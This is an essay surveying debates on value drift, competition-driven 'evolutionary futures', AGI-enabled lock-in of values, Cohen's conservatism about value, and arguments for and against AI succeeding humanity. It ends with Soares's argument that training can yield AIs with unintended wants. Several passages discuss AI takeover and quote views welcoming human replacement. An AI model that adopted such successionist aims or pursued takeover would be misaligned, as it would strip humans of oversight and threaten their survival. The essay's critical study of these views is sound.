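If Garfinkel is right, the largest changes in values are caused by new technology, which people could in principle restrain. In a world that stopped adopting new technology, fashions and religions would still come and go, but values would probably not change again as much as they did after farming. Whether anyone could restrain technology in practice depends on whether those who held back would lose out to everyone else.

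### Competition and what could stop it

Assadi's paper explains how people making deliberate choices can produce a future that almost none of them would have chosen. He calls this an "evolutionary future" when competition is the cause. The term does not imply that the outcome is bad, and it does not cover every disappointing result. A compromise that leaves all parties somewhat unhappy still counts as a choice, as does a market that a government sets up for a purpose.

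Assadi's main historical example is agriculture. Farming feeds more people per acre than foraging does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Foragers could then move away, die or start farming, and after thousands of years almost everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

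Competition can also change what the competitors want. Assadi imagines an economy of digital minds that are easy to copy and modify. The minds that work hardest, or fear failure most, get more work and leave more copies. After enough rounds of copying, goals that do not help with the work may disappear, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds might stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete. Even if people later gained the power to stop competition and choose the future, competition would already have shaped their values.

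Modern societies seem free to keep policies and institutions that don't help them compete, but Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels even though, he argues, nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions make those countries less competitive. Constitutions and religions survive for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. People can make such choices because they live far above subsistence, but if growth ever reaches a limit, rising population might remove the surplus. Technology also now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to win before conditions change, but selection would have time to work if innovation slowed.

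Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but have results nobody wants. It might form voluntarily, or a country whose economy had far outgrown the others' might conquer them. Britain went from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent after it industrialised, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95. (Britain's output grew about 17 times relative to everyone else's, and the same growth from 15 percent would give only about 76, though that might still be enough.) But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years would still cover only a small part of the time left for life on Earth.

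Independent parties could coordinate strongly without a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along one spot each day, so that everybody got a turn at the good ones, and they enforced the rules themselves. States have similarly coordinated on a global scale to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Coordination often fails because the parties can't verify each other's claims or trust each other's promises. Better lie detection or new cryptographic methods might help them verify claims.

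The remaining possibility is that defence has a strong advantage over attack. If conquest became nearly impossible, a community could adopt an uncompetitive way of life without losing its territory to more efficient neighbours.

Assadi combines the three into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail to appear:

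*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who puts each term at one half gets 12.5 percent, and someone who puts each at one fifth gets 0.8 percent. Moderate confidence in each safeguard therefore justifies great confidence that at least one will appear, but only if the later terms stay low once the earlier safeguards have failed. They may not, because states that have failed to form a world government may well distrust each other, which makes coordination less likely too. The true probability could also exceed the bound, since a world government might exist and do nothing to stop competition.

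The paper therefore doesn't show that unchosen change is unavoidable. Stone Age foragers could not have made a worldwide agreement about farming, so their failure to make one is poor evidence about whether people with satellites, treaties and perhaps AI negotiators could. Assadi regards the question as open. He warns that trying to prevent an evolutionary future might fail or create serious risks, and he leaves it to others to decide how bad such a future would be.

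### How AI could make lock-in possible

Stopping competition would not by itself stop value drift. Even under the most secure world government, people would still die, and their children would still disagree with them. Ending drift altogether would require a way to pass values from one generation to the next without loss. For most of history, the best available method was to write them down and hope later readers would understand and agree.

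Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI could remove this limit. They claim that AGI would make it technologically feasible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of a wide variety of values far into the future. They also claim it would be feasible to build AGI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

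The first claim relies on ordinary error correction in digital storage. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file and regularly compares them. If one copy has changed, it is corrected to match the other two, so an error survives only if two copies go wrong in the same place between checks. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in that place, the chance of losing the original is about three in a trillion, and more copies reduce it further.

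Even a perfect copy of a constitution is not enough to prevent value drift, because somebody has to apply it to situations its drafters never imagined. As MacAskill pointed out, software need not die, so the same AGI could go on interpreting the values it started with. Assadi, who draws on an earlier version of this work, adds that it could respond intelligently to threats against the computers that store it. If its goals began to drift, its operators or other AGIs might restore it to an earlier state. Human institutions can preserve their founders' writings, but they cannot keep the founders alive to interpret them or restore the founders' earlier values if those change.

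The claim that this is feasible is a modest one. Somebody would first have to build AGI that reliably pursued the chosen values, which nobody yet knows how to do. The resulting institution would need enough power to resist rivals at home and, as Finnveden pointed out to Assadi, any alien civilisation it met. Only the people in charge at the start would have to agree to it. Assadi counts this as humanity choosing its future, even if a small group makes the choice at a single moment.

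Hanson argues that people should not single out AI, because values would change without it. But if Finnveden and colleagues are right, AI could also be the first technology to make such change optional, which would undermine the claim that drift is unavoidable. One reply to Garfinkel's post raised the worry that humanity may never have controlled its future but might have the potential to, and that misaligned AI could destroy that potential. The lack of control in the past is not evidence against this possibility.

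Garfinkel noted that missing a chance to lock things in is bad only if the generation in charge would choose a better future than the one that would otherwise happen.

### Whether descendants should choose for themselves

Even if people could stop value drift, doing so might be unfair. We would resent it if the people of 1500 had permanently fixed our values, and our descendants could resent us for fixing theirs. On this view, drift is acceptable even when we dislike the result, because later people are entitled to decide what they become.

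C. S. Lewis (1944) gave an influential version of this worry in *The Abolition of Man*. The book attacks the idea that values are merely natural facts about human psychology, which science might learn to alter. Lewis wrote that all long-term exercises of power "must mean the power of earlier generations over later ones". He argued that if parents used contraception for selective breeding, their descendants would, "without their concurrent voice", be what one generation had preferred.

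Lewis argued that this power was limited in the past, because each generation shaped the next but also rebelled against tradition and so resisted its predecessors. He feared that one generation would eventually learn to control human nature completely. It would throw off the influence of everyone before it and dominate everyone after it, and within that generation a few hundred "conditioners" would rule billions. Earlier teachers also tried to shape their pupils, but Lewis thought they answered to the same objective morality they taught. He compared them to old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners would recognise no such standard, and would treat their descendants as a poultry-keeper treats chicks, for purposes the chicks know nothing about.

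The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responded to Lewis in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He took the worry seriously, because people who succeeded in aligning powerful AI might be in much the same position as the conditioners. But he thought Lewis defined tyranny too broadly. If shaping values without an objective morality is always tyranny, and there is no objective morality, then ordinary parents are tyrants too. Parents can't avoid this by teaching a small child only what the child would endorse, because the child doesn't yet have settled values.

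Carlsmith also distinguished creating a person from altering one. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. Diverting the boulder is not the same as breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain while she sleeps. Most of our influence on distant generations is like diverting the boulder, because our choices affect which people will exist.

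Bob isn't unfree just because someone foresaw his choice, either. Carlsmith imagines giving Bob a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. Bob will choose joy, as his creator expected, but he can think about it for as long as he likes, and no one is threatening him. His values would have had causes in any case. If having values with causes makes someone a slave, then everyone is a slave, including people whose values come entirely from evolution and chance.

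Carlsmith argues that if we leave future values alone, natural selection, accident and whichever other people are still trying to influence the future will determine them. He sees no reason in principle to prefer those influences (nature also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps), though he thinks it is often wise to leave room for them.

These replies succeed against the claim that any deliberate influence on descendants enslaves them, but they are weaker against concerns about lock-in. Parents who teach their children to be generous leave them able to raise the grandchildren differently. An institution that preserves one set of values for a million years takes that ability away from everyone later, even if each of them is as free as Bob in other respects. Carlsmith recognises this danger, giving the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself, and argues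 that civilisation should become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice. He also concedes that current AI training looks more like altering Alice than creating Bob, because developers repeatedly adjust a system that already exists and might come to have values of its own.

Fairness to descendants is therefore a good reason to oppose lock-in, but it doesn't justify accepting whatever drift produces. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that no generation chooses. If competition determines what our descendants become, leaving the future alone doesn't leave the choice to them. The foragers' grandchildren who took up farming because their neighbours had taken the best land were not exercising a right their ancestors had respected. Descendants would get a real choice only if somebody restrained competition enough to give them one, without also deciding the result.

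### Hanson's alarm about cultural drift

Since 2024, Hanson himself has warned that human values are changing for the worse. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of his talk at that year's Manifest conference, describes him as "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem". In a passage reprinted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he wrote that he deeply loves his culture but now sees it as broken and feels betrayed.

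Hanson's reasoning comes from evolution. A culture is adaptive if it helps its group survive and spread. When there were hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, famine and war often destroyed the ones that worked badly, so most of the survivors were adaptive. Today a few hundred national cultures have largely merged into a single elite one. This leaves few alternatives, and selection among them is weak because peace and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die. Meanwhile the environment changes quickly, and activists push for cultural changes that have little to do with survival. Hanson therefore expects values to drift away from what a civilisation needs to last. Differences in fertility are the main pressure still working against this drift, and they take centuries to have an effect.

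This is partly compatible with Hanson's 2023 argument. Biologists use "drift" for change that selection does not cause, and Hanson uses "cultural drift" in a similar way, whereas value drift in the broad sense includes any kind of change. He can accept descendants whose values would horrify us, as long as those values help them survive, and still fear values that would lead to collapse.

But Hanson can't also hold that people should accept cultural change because it is normal, since he now thinks that the current course of human values is dangerous and that people should try to alter it. *The End of Culture*, from July 2026, proposes replacing accidental change with "deliberate steering". People would have to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps by practising on companies. They would need more competent governments, such as ones whose leaders lose their jobs when prediction markets expect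 their group to do badly. They would also have to place more value on adaptation itself, which he considers the hardest part. Someone who wants to steer human values towards kindness or tradition faces the same practical difficulties, and disagrees with Hanson mainly about which values to aim for.

He also thinks AI might help. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he wrote that he had become a bit more optimistic, provided that human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls. Most people oppose letting capitalism run much more of human life, but they seem readier to let it run the world of AIs, where competition could select for adaptive cultures again. This might not happen if people love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, as they protect humans, or fear them so much that they pass laws forcing them to follow human culture. On this view, alignment, which most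 AI researchers regard as a safeguard, could stop AI from correcting cultural drift.

The proposed cure closely resembles the process Assadi describes, in which competition among digital minds leads to a world almost nobody would have chosen. Hanson can reply that a collapse would be worse. But a commenter on his post asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. In a separate comment, a reader objected that Hanson used "adaptive" to mean several different things. For example, a culture can spread without raising its members' birth rate, and an AI can earn profits for its owner without benefiting human culture.

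Hanson counts AIs as descendants, so he could regard their success as ours even if humans no longer had a part in it. Someone who cares about humanity in particular, not just about having lasting successors, has no reason to agree.

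## The case for keeping what already exists, including humanity

Anyone who cares about humanity in particular must think that a thing can matter as the individual it is, as well as for qualities that a replacement might share. The best-known defence of this idea is *Rescuing conservatism*, by the Marxist G. A. Cohen (2011), which argues for a bias towards keeping what has value, even when people could replace it with something of greater value. Cohen's conservatism is a claim about how to value things properly, and he remained a socialist while holding it.

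Cohen argued against the view that valuable things matter only for the value they carry. Classical utilitarianism is the most familiar example. If a happy person matters only because of her happiness, nothing is lost when someone equally happy takes her place, and something is gained if the newcomer is happier.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain Cohen's alternative with a sculpture and a dress. Michelangelo's *David* is beautiful whatever anyone feels about it. Cohen thought we should value this particular sculpture as well as its beauty, and he called this extra component particular value. A wedding dress may be ordinary, but its owner keeps it because of her history with it, and she would turn down a finer dress she had never worn. Cohen called this personal value. The difference matters for humanity because particular value gives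 everyone a reason to protect a thing, while personal value gives a reason mainly to people attached to it.

### A slightly better sculpture

Suppose Michelangelo has carved *David* from a unique piece of material, and later realises that he could use it to make an even more beautiful sculpture of Eve, but only by destroying *David*. Everybody agrees that *Eve* would be better, and he is certain to finish it. Pugh and colleagues use this case to show that Cohen's view implies Michelangelo should leave *David* alone.

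Suppose *David* has 100 units of beauty and *Eve* has 105. People who care only about the total would replace *David* with *Eve* and gain 5 units. A conservative gives *David* extra weight because it already exists, say 20 units, and so would give it up only for a sculpture with more than 120 units of beauty. The extra weight doesn't make *David* more beautiful, so Michelangelo should carve *Eve* if he still has the uncut block, and should keep *Eve* if he carved it first.

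Other considerations can outweigh the bias. Pugh and colleagues describe a family with an arthritic old dog, Jessie, who could put her down and accept a livelier puppy. On Cohen's view they should keep her, even though the puppy would make a better pet. If Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to put her down, but the family should still mourn her, which someone who cared only about total value would have no reason to do.

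In a variation, Michelangelo has enough material for both *David* and *Eve*. Just after finishing *Eve*, he thinks of something better, but making it would require destroying *Eve*. Pugh and colleagues find the case for destruction much stronger here, because nobody has spent centuries admiring *Eve*. They conclude that reasons based on a shared history are usually stronger than reasons based on existence alone.

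If the extra weight comes from history, a critic can try to do without Cohen's principle. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who want to maximise value can count historical significance as part of it. *David* would then be worth 120 and *Eve* 105, so keeping *David* would be the better outcome. The paper adds that this may not capture everything, since preserving historically significant things can seem more important than creating more of them.

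In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel favours a different explanation, which he calls object-affecting conservatism. By analogy with person-affecting ethics, the idea is that destroying *David* is bad for *David*, whereas leaving *Eve* uncarved is not bad for anything, because there is no *Eve*.

### When a preference for the status quo is rational

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argued that some preferences for keeping what already exists are fully rational. The paper opens with the Coca-Cola Company's decision in 1985 to replace its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers did not dislike the taste of the new drink, but they objected to losing the old one, and the company brought it back.

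Nebel defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. He dropped the word "inappropriate" from Bostrom and Ord's definition so that the definition would not settle in advance whether the bias is inappropriate. A good sign of the bias is that a person would lose the preference on learning that the option was not the status quo.

His argument can be set out in four steps:

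1. If conservatism about value is true, the existence of a valuable thing helps to give people a reason to keep it.
2. That reason would not exist if the thing did not.
3. So people who respond correctly to such reasons will sometimes prefer whichever valuable thing exists, and would have preferred the other one if it had existed instead.
4. Preferences that respond correctly to reasons are rational, so these are rational, even though they fit the definition of status quo bias.

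Nebel did not claim that being the status quo is itself a reason. The reason comes from the existence of something valuable.

Psychologists detect status quo bias by showing that an option becomes more popular when they label it as the existing one. If Nebel is right, that pattern alone doesn't prove a mistake, because a careful conservative choosing between *David* and *Eve* would show it too. To show that the preference is a mistake, a critic must also argue either that conservatism about value is false or that it doesn't apply to the case. It clearly doesn't apply to the subjects who imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle, since there is little reason to cherish a particular mix of shares.

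Conservatism about value also allows a reply to the reversal test, one that Bostrom and Ord did not list. Almost everyone would reject both a proposal to make the Mona Lisa's smile slightly wider and a proposal to make it slightly narrower, and they would not have to believe that Leonardo found the ideal width. Either change would damage a painting that people have reason to keep as it is.

But Bostrom and Ord were discussing quantities such as average intelligence, and people don't value an average in the way they value a particular person or thing. An opponent who borrows Cohen's argument has to name something valuable that a higher average would destroy. If children born next year scored a few points higher on intelligence tests, every existing person, friendship and university would still be there. The conservative answer is therefore weak against small enhancements, where the reversal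 test works well, and stronger against a transition that would destroy many valuable things at once.

The case for Cohen's view also risks circularity. Much of its support comes from intuitions about cases like *David*, and a critic may suspect that status quo bias produced those intuitions. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid this problem by arguing that certain ordinary qualities of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly justify conserving it. This proposal doesn't require defending a general bias towards what exists, but its supporters must say which qualities these are and whether humanity has them.

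### What this means for enhancement

Cohen thought enhancement could threaten existing value. He described a man who replaces defective parts of his flesh, including some of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene "ghastly". He also considered a genetic technique for removing envy. He would not want to eliminate all our bad features, partly because they are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

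Pugh and colleagues thought this objection was better than most because it does not rely on religion, disgust or the idea that unnatural things are wrong. They developed it as far as they could and considered drugs that sharpen thought, increase altruism, lift the mood, lengthen life and strengthen love. They concluded that it does not justify rejecting enhancement in general and may even favour some forms, because enhancement can preserve valuable features of human beings.

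Longer life is the clearest case. Existing people are valuable particulars, and ageing destroys them. As Pugh and colleagues note, the reasoning against replacing Jessie with a puppy also favours extending the lives of existing people over replacing them with a new generation. So a conservative about value has a reason to want the healthy sixty-year-old to take her pill. A bioconservative who tells her to accept ageing needs a different argument, such as Cohen's separate suggestion that people should accept some things as given. That suggestion resembles Sandel's complaint about the drive for mastery.

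Pugh and colleagues conceded that Cohen's arguments may limit how people should enhance themselves. If a shared history contributes to value, it matters how a person changes. A woman who becomes more patient over twenty years with the help of a mild drug, while her old friends watch it happen, still has the relationships and memories that connect her with her earlier self. An operation that gave her the same temperament overnight but erased her memories would destroy much of what her friends valued, even if she scored higher on every test of character.

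### Humanity as something to keep

AI successors, unlike enhanced people, would take humanity's place. What existing thing would be lost?

If AIs replaced humanity by killing all eight billion people, that would be a catastrophe, but we don't need Cohen's view to explain why killing people is wrong. His view matters more if the transition is peaceful. If people gradually stopped having children, everyone alive enjoyed a long and happy life, and AIs then inherited the world, no one's life would be cut short and the only thing to end would be humanity itself.

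Can someone value that in the way Cohen valued *David*? The philosopher Samuel Scheffler took up a related question in his 2015 Uehiro Lectures at Oxford. He argued that our reasons for caring about future generations depend on our existing values and attachments, and on a conservative disposition to preserve and sustain what we value. This disposition can give us reasons to care about people who don't exist yet, because many of the things we value now, such as languages and sciences, will last only if somebody carries them on.

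Humanity can survive the death of everyone now alive without surviving its replacement by AI, and the same distinction applies to an orchestra. Everyone who played in the Vienna Philharmonic in 1850 is dead, yet the orchestra still exists because newcomers joined a few at a time and learned from the players already there. If the management dismissed all the players tomorrow and installed machines that played better, most people would say the orchestra had closed.

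But suppose the machines joined one at a time over a century, and each learned the orchestra's style from its colleagues. It would then be much less obvious that the orchestra had closed. Hanson sees AI descendants in roughly this way. A conservative who disagrees has to explain which connections between generations must continue. If shared practices are enough, some AIs might qualify. If human bodies and families are essential, the conservative needs to say why, since the value of keeping a language or a science does not obviously depend on them.

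Conservatism about value does not simply favour humans. Particular value gives everyone a reason to preserve whatever has it, so aliens with no ties to us should be reluctant to destroy humanity, as a visitor to Florence who dislikes sculpture should be reluctant to smash *David*. If a flourishing AI civilisation already existed and humans could replace it with a slightly better human one, Cohen's reasoning would favour leaving the AIs alone, whereas a person who simply preferred humans would make the swap. An opponent who relies on Cohen can therefore resist a posthuman transition beforehand but may have to defend its results afterwards.

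### The charge of partiality

Some people would welcome replacement. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, the podcaster who interviewed Hanson, held an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. Over drinks, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would not mind if humans died out, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

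Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. Even if succession were inevitable, that advice would not follow, since people reasonably resist death for as long as they can.

Successionists often accuse their opponents of speciesism, meaning an unjustified preference for one's own species. Samuel recalls that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of this in 2015. Hanson and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett have made more careful versions of the accusation.

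Hanson's argument about what he calls "fertile factions" starts from evolution. Partiality towards one's own side can be adaptive, because a group whose members help one another may leave more descendants, who inherit the habit. Hanson contends that favouring biological descendants over artificial ones is a partiality with no such rationale.

Hanson's argument looks doubtful as a claim about genes. AIs carry none of our DNA, so a gene that made people prefer building AIs to having babies would soon disappear. The argument is more plausible if ideas and habits count as part of the inheritance. Even then, an attachment is not unreasonable just because it lacks an adaptive rationale. People love adopted children and nurse elderly dogs, and few would stop on learning that this did nothing for their lineage. Many successionists themselves appeal to impartial concern for every conscious being,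 which also has no obvious evolutionary rationale.

Barnett directs his argument at effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) who want to delay AI for safety's sake. They usually argue that the future could contain so much value that even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing it outweighs almost anything else, and that delaying AI would reduce that risk. Barnett replies that an asteroid impact might end civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humans could build a civilisation of their own, with conscious inhabitants. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all conscious beings cannot assume that such a future would be worthless.

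Let *H* be the value of the long-term future if humans keep control and *A* its value if AIs take over. Then lowering the probability of a takeover by one percentage point is worth

0.01 × (*H* − *A*).

Treating a takeover like an asteroid means setting *A* at zero. If *A* is nine tenths of *H*, the benefit of preventing a takeover is only a tenth as large as it seemed, and if *A* is greater than *H*, preventing one does harm. Barnett thinks that people who ignore this possibility are relying on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian assumption.

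He accepts that being killed by AIs would be terrible for existing people. But he thinks their interests often favour faster AI development, because advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing in time to save many of them. He suggests that people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 percent have a good practical reason to want AI sooner.

Barnett is right that the usual comparison with an asteroid relies on an unstated assumption, but the formula also shows that a utilitarian needs little to restore the case for delay. If *H* is astronomically large, then a thousandth of *H* is too, and would still outweigh the interests of everyone now alive. The case therefore depends almost entirely on whether *A* is smaller or larger than *H*. Barnett grants that there could be utilitarian reasons to think *A* is smaller, for instance if AIs were not conscious, but says effective altruists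 have rarely argued for them in detail.

One reader accused Barnett of shifting the burden of proof. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetrical, because an AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgement. But suspending judgement is different from assuming that an AI civilisation and a human one have equal expected value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AIs would have no experiences, so that their civilisation would be worth nothing to a utilitarian. For the expected values to be equal, a conscious AI civilisation would have to be worth twice as much as a human one on average. That may be true, but it needs an argument as much as the opposite claim does.

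Barnett's diagnosis that reasons like Cohen's are not utilitarian is hardly an accusation against a conservative about value, since Cohen rejected the maximising view from the start. Barnett's argument is a problem for people who claim to be impartial maximisers but still oppose AI succession. He also describes the object of their concern as an abstract genetic category, much as Faggella told his audience not to tie morality to 23 chromosomes. But few people love a genome, and they want to continue something more like the orchestra than the DNA of its players.

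Barnett compares replacement by AI with the way each generation dies and another takes over. The comparison is a good reply to someone who values only present individuals, since they die either way, but not to someone who values humanity as a continuing whole, because humanity continues through new generations.

### Preferring humans openly

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher and critic of successionism, openly prefers human continuity and does not present this preference as the result of an impartial calculation. A reader of Barnett's post took the same position, saying that he valued the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and that he was happy to accept the implications.

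This position is stronger than it may look. Nebel argued that subjectivists about reasons, who think our reasons to prefer things depend ultimately on what we already want, cannot plausibly condemn status quo bias as irrational. Requiring a rational preference to survive full information would not rule out the bias, because many people who prefer the status quo are not missing any relevant facts. Requiring people to ignore which option is the status quo would assume that the bias is irrational, which is what the subjectivist needs to show. Likewise, if Panickssery's preference for humanity survives her learning everything there is to know about AIs, a subjectivist has no obvious ground for calling it irrational.

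An openly stated preference gives people who don't share it no reason to agree. Some readers of the successionism debate say that humans living ten thousand years from now are no more "us" to them than AIs would be. Panickssery cannot show that they are mistaken, but she can object that they would be imposing their indifference on everyone else. That objection is serious if most people want their descendants to inherit the world. But it concerns who gets to decide, and it would no longer apply if most people came to share the indifference.

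Samuel tries to give a reason for preferring to keep humanity. Successionists say that humans should give way to a more valuable kind of being, and she asks who it would be more valuable to. On her view, value is always value to someone, never value from a cosmic vantage point, and "we're valuable to us".

If she is right, the successionist argument fails because it depends on a neutral ranking of worlds. Nobody can claim that a world of AIs would be better, regardless of whom it is better for, and infer that humans should make room for it. But her argument does not establish that humans should prevail over AIs. Conscious AIs would be valuable to themselves, so they could adopt her slogan too. Her view also fits poorly with Cohen's idea of particular value, which he thought a thing could have regardless of anyone's relation to it. It is much closer to personal value, since it treats humanity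 as mattering to us the way a wedding dress matters to the bride.

Samuel concedes to the successionists that humans have never been a fixed category. Farming changed our jaws and algorithms are now changing our attention, she writes, and nobody should expect people to look the same in a thousand years, let alone a million. She therefore thinks it is not enough to find value only in humans as they are now. She cites Pope Leo's recent encyclical, which calls on people to "remain profoundly human", as a response that gives too little guidance about what humans should become.

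Her concession makes it harder to say who counts as "us". If the people of 3026 have altered brains and new senses, their world may be valuable to them without being valuable to anyone like Samuel. She can't reject AI successors merely because they would be different, since our own descendants will be too. She needs to know which parts of being human matter most to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and she can't learn that from the claim that value is always value to someone.

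Other critics of successionism rely on its resemblance to eugenics. Tech Policy Press's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* classes both uploading and replacement by autonomous AIs as forms of "digital eugenics". The comparison is partly apt, because some successionists rank kinds of beings and would let the lower kind disappear. But eugenicists also coerced people and relied on bad science, and a voluntary transition might involve neither, so the label doesn't settle whether such a transition would be good.

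### Why successionist ideas spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asks why these ideas catch on, whether or not they are true. His answer relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, yet see themselves as good people. They may also feel sad that machines will surpass human achievements, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side of history, and have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. It would be a relief to believe that replacing humanity is progress and that the builders are its heroes.

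According to Kulveit, people build a belief in AI succession from ideas that are already popular. Misanthropy makes the loss of humanity seem smaller. The language of civil rights makes resistance to AI look like bigotry. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", which makes handing over the world to them sound like leaving an inheritance. Claims that succession is inevitable make objecting seem pointless.

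This could all be true without making successionism false. People can reach a correct conclusion because it comforts them, and Kulveit says he is not examining whether the claims are true. If such explanations were refutations, they would refute almost any opinion about AI, since similar ones are available for the other side. One commenter mentioned the suggestion that people believe in catastrophic AI risk because they enjoy having a momentous secret, and Hanson traces much of the fear of AI to a fear of change.

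If Kulveit is right that successionism would spread among AI developers whether or not it was true, then its popularity at a symposium is weak evidence for it, and so is the elegance of an argument that casts its audience as heroes. Like the experiments on status quo bias, his account gives a reason to be suspicious of a view but doesn't show that the view is false. In reply to the commenter, Kulveit said he doubted that careful reasoning explained much of the spread, because people can construct profound-sounding arguments for almost any view about ultimate value. That is a reason for caution about every such view, including his own.

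Kulveit does believe that successionism is false and dangerous, and lists his reasons in an appendix. The most relevant here is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then rely on the much bolder claim that the kind we are likely to get if nobody intervenes would be good. A conservative could consistently accept the modest claim, since Cohen's bias can be outweighed. Kulveit also thinks that humans could become far wiser, individually and together, and that any decision to hand over the world should be theirs.

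### How much change a conservative can accept

Cohen declined to say how far people should act on his bias toward keeping what exists when it conflicts with other principles. Harry's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints his essay, also describes the bias as not absolute. So his view does not imply that humanity must stay as it is, and he does not specify how good an alternative would have to be.

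Conservatism about value clearly permits additions. When Michelangelo had enough material for both sculptures, nobody had to choose between them. Likewise, a conservative about value need not object to creating AIs or posthumans alongside ordinary people, but has grounds to object if the newcomers displace the people who were there first. Assadi's account of competition suggests that this might happen without anyone intending it, so even a conservative who welcomes the newcomers has a reason to want protections for existing people.

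Replacement is harder to judge, and a fixed amount of extra weight gives odd results. The owner of the sculpture worth 100, who gives it an extra weight of 20, would refuse to exchange it for one worth 115. If she had accepted, she would have given the new sculpture the same extra weight and refused to exchange it for one worth 130. Yet she would exchange the original directly for the one worth 130. A conservative who reasoned this way about society would reject each of two modest reforms but approve a revolution with the same result.

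The natural fix is to let the weight given to keeping something depend on how much a change would destroy. Replacing a cracked roof tile destroys almost nothing compared with demolishing the house. If history matters in the way Pugh and colleagues think, the replacement tiles will also become part of the family's home over time, so a house that has lost every original tile over three centuries may still be the house the family loves. This allows for a great deal of gradual enhancement and fits Samuel's view that humans will change while remaining a "we" worth keeping.

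Very large promises are a more serious threat. Faggella told his audience that AIs might create forms of value we could never dream of. If such a future were a million times better than ours, giving what already exists an extra weight of 20 percent, or even 2,000 percent, would make no difference. A conservative can set the weight so high that nothing could exceed it, but then the family could never put Jessie down, however much she suffered. The better reply is to demand evidence for the promise. Michelangelo's *Eve* was certain to be finished and everyone agreed that she would be better, but neither is true of any AI successor. Existing people also have rights that protect them from being killed to bring about a better world, even if the promise is true.

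Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, proposes a basis for judging when conservatism goes too far. He argues that people become attached to valuable and even fairly neutral things in their lives, and that breaking these attachments is painful. This gives us a reason to favour things that somebody is attached to over things that nobody is. On this account, the case for keeping humanity is strong today because billions of people are attached to it. But the case is only as strong as that attachment, which might fade over several generations if people grew fonder of AIs than of one another. Anyone who thinks humanity would be worth keeping even in that case needs Cohen's particular value, or another reason that does not depend on people's feelings.

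The argument in dispute was about replacing human values, which can't be preserved the way a sculpture can. People can keep *David* by leaving it alone in a dry room, but a living language or moral tradition survives only while people use it, and they change it as they use it. Latin has hardly changed for centuries because it has no native speakers. A conservative who loves a living tradition therefore has reason to make sure people remain to carry it on, but no reason to lock in its present form.

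## The case that rapid change through AI would be harmful

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose building superhuman AI with current methods, but they are not conservatives in Cohen's sense. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement on their book's website, they write warmly about people who want humanity to explore new worlds and transform itself, and who would feel betrayed if humanity built thinking machines only to enslave them. They also believe a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe if people crafted it carefully enough. They object to giving power to machines when nobody knows what those machines will want. Someone could share that objection and not mind if present values disappeared.

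### From good behaviour to strange wants

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used the comparison between AI training and natural selection to argue that "you don't get what you train for." While our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty things led them to eat healthily, it made little practical difference whether they wanted nourishment or only the taste, but it mattered a great deal once people invented Oreos and Doritos.

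Applied to AI, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewards an AI for behaving well in the situations that come up during training.
2. Many different sets of wants would produce the same good behaviour in those situations.
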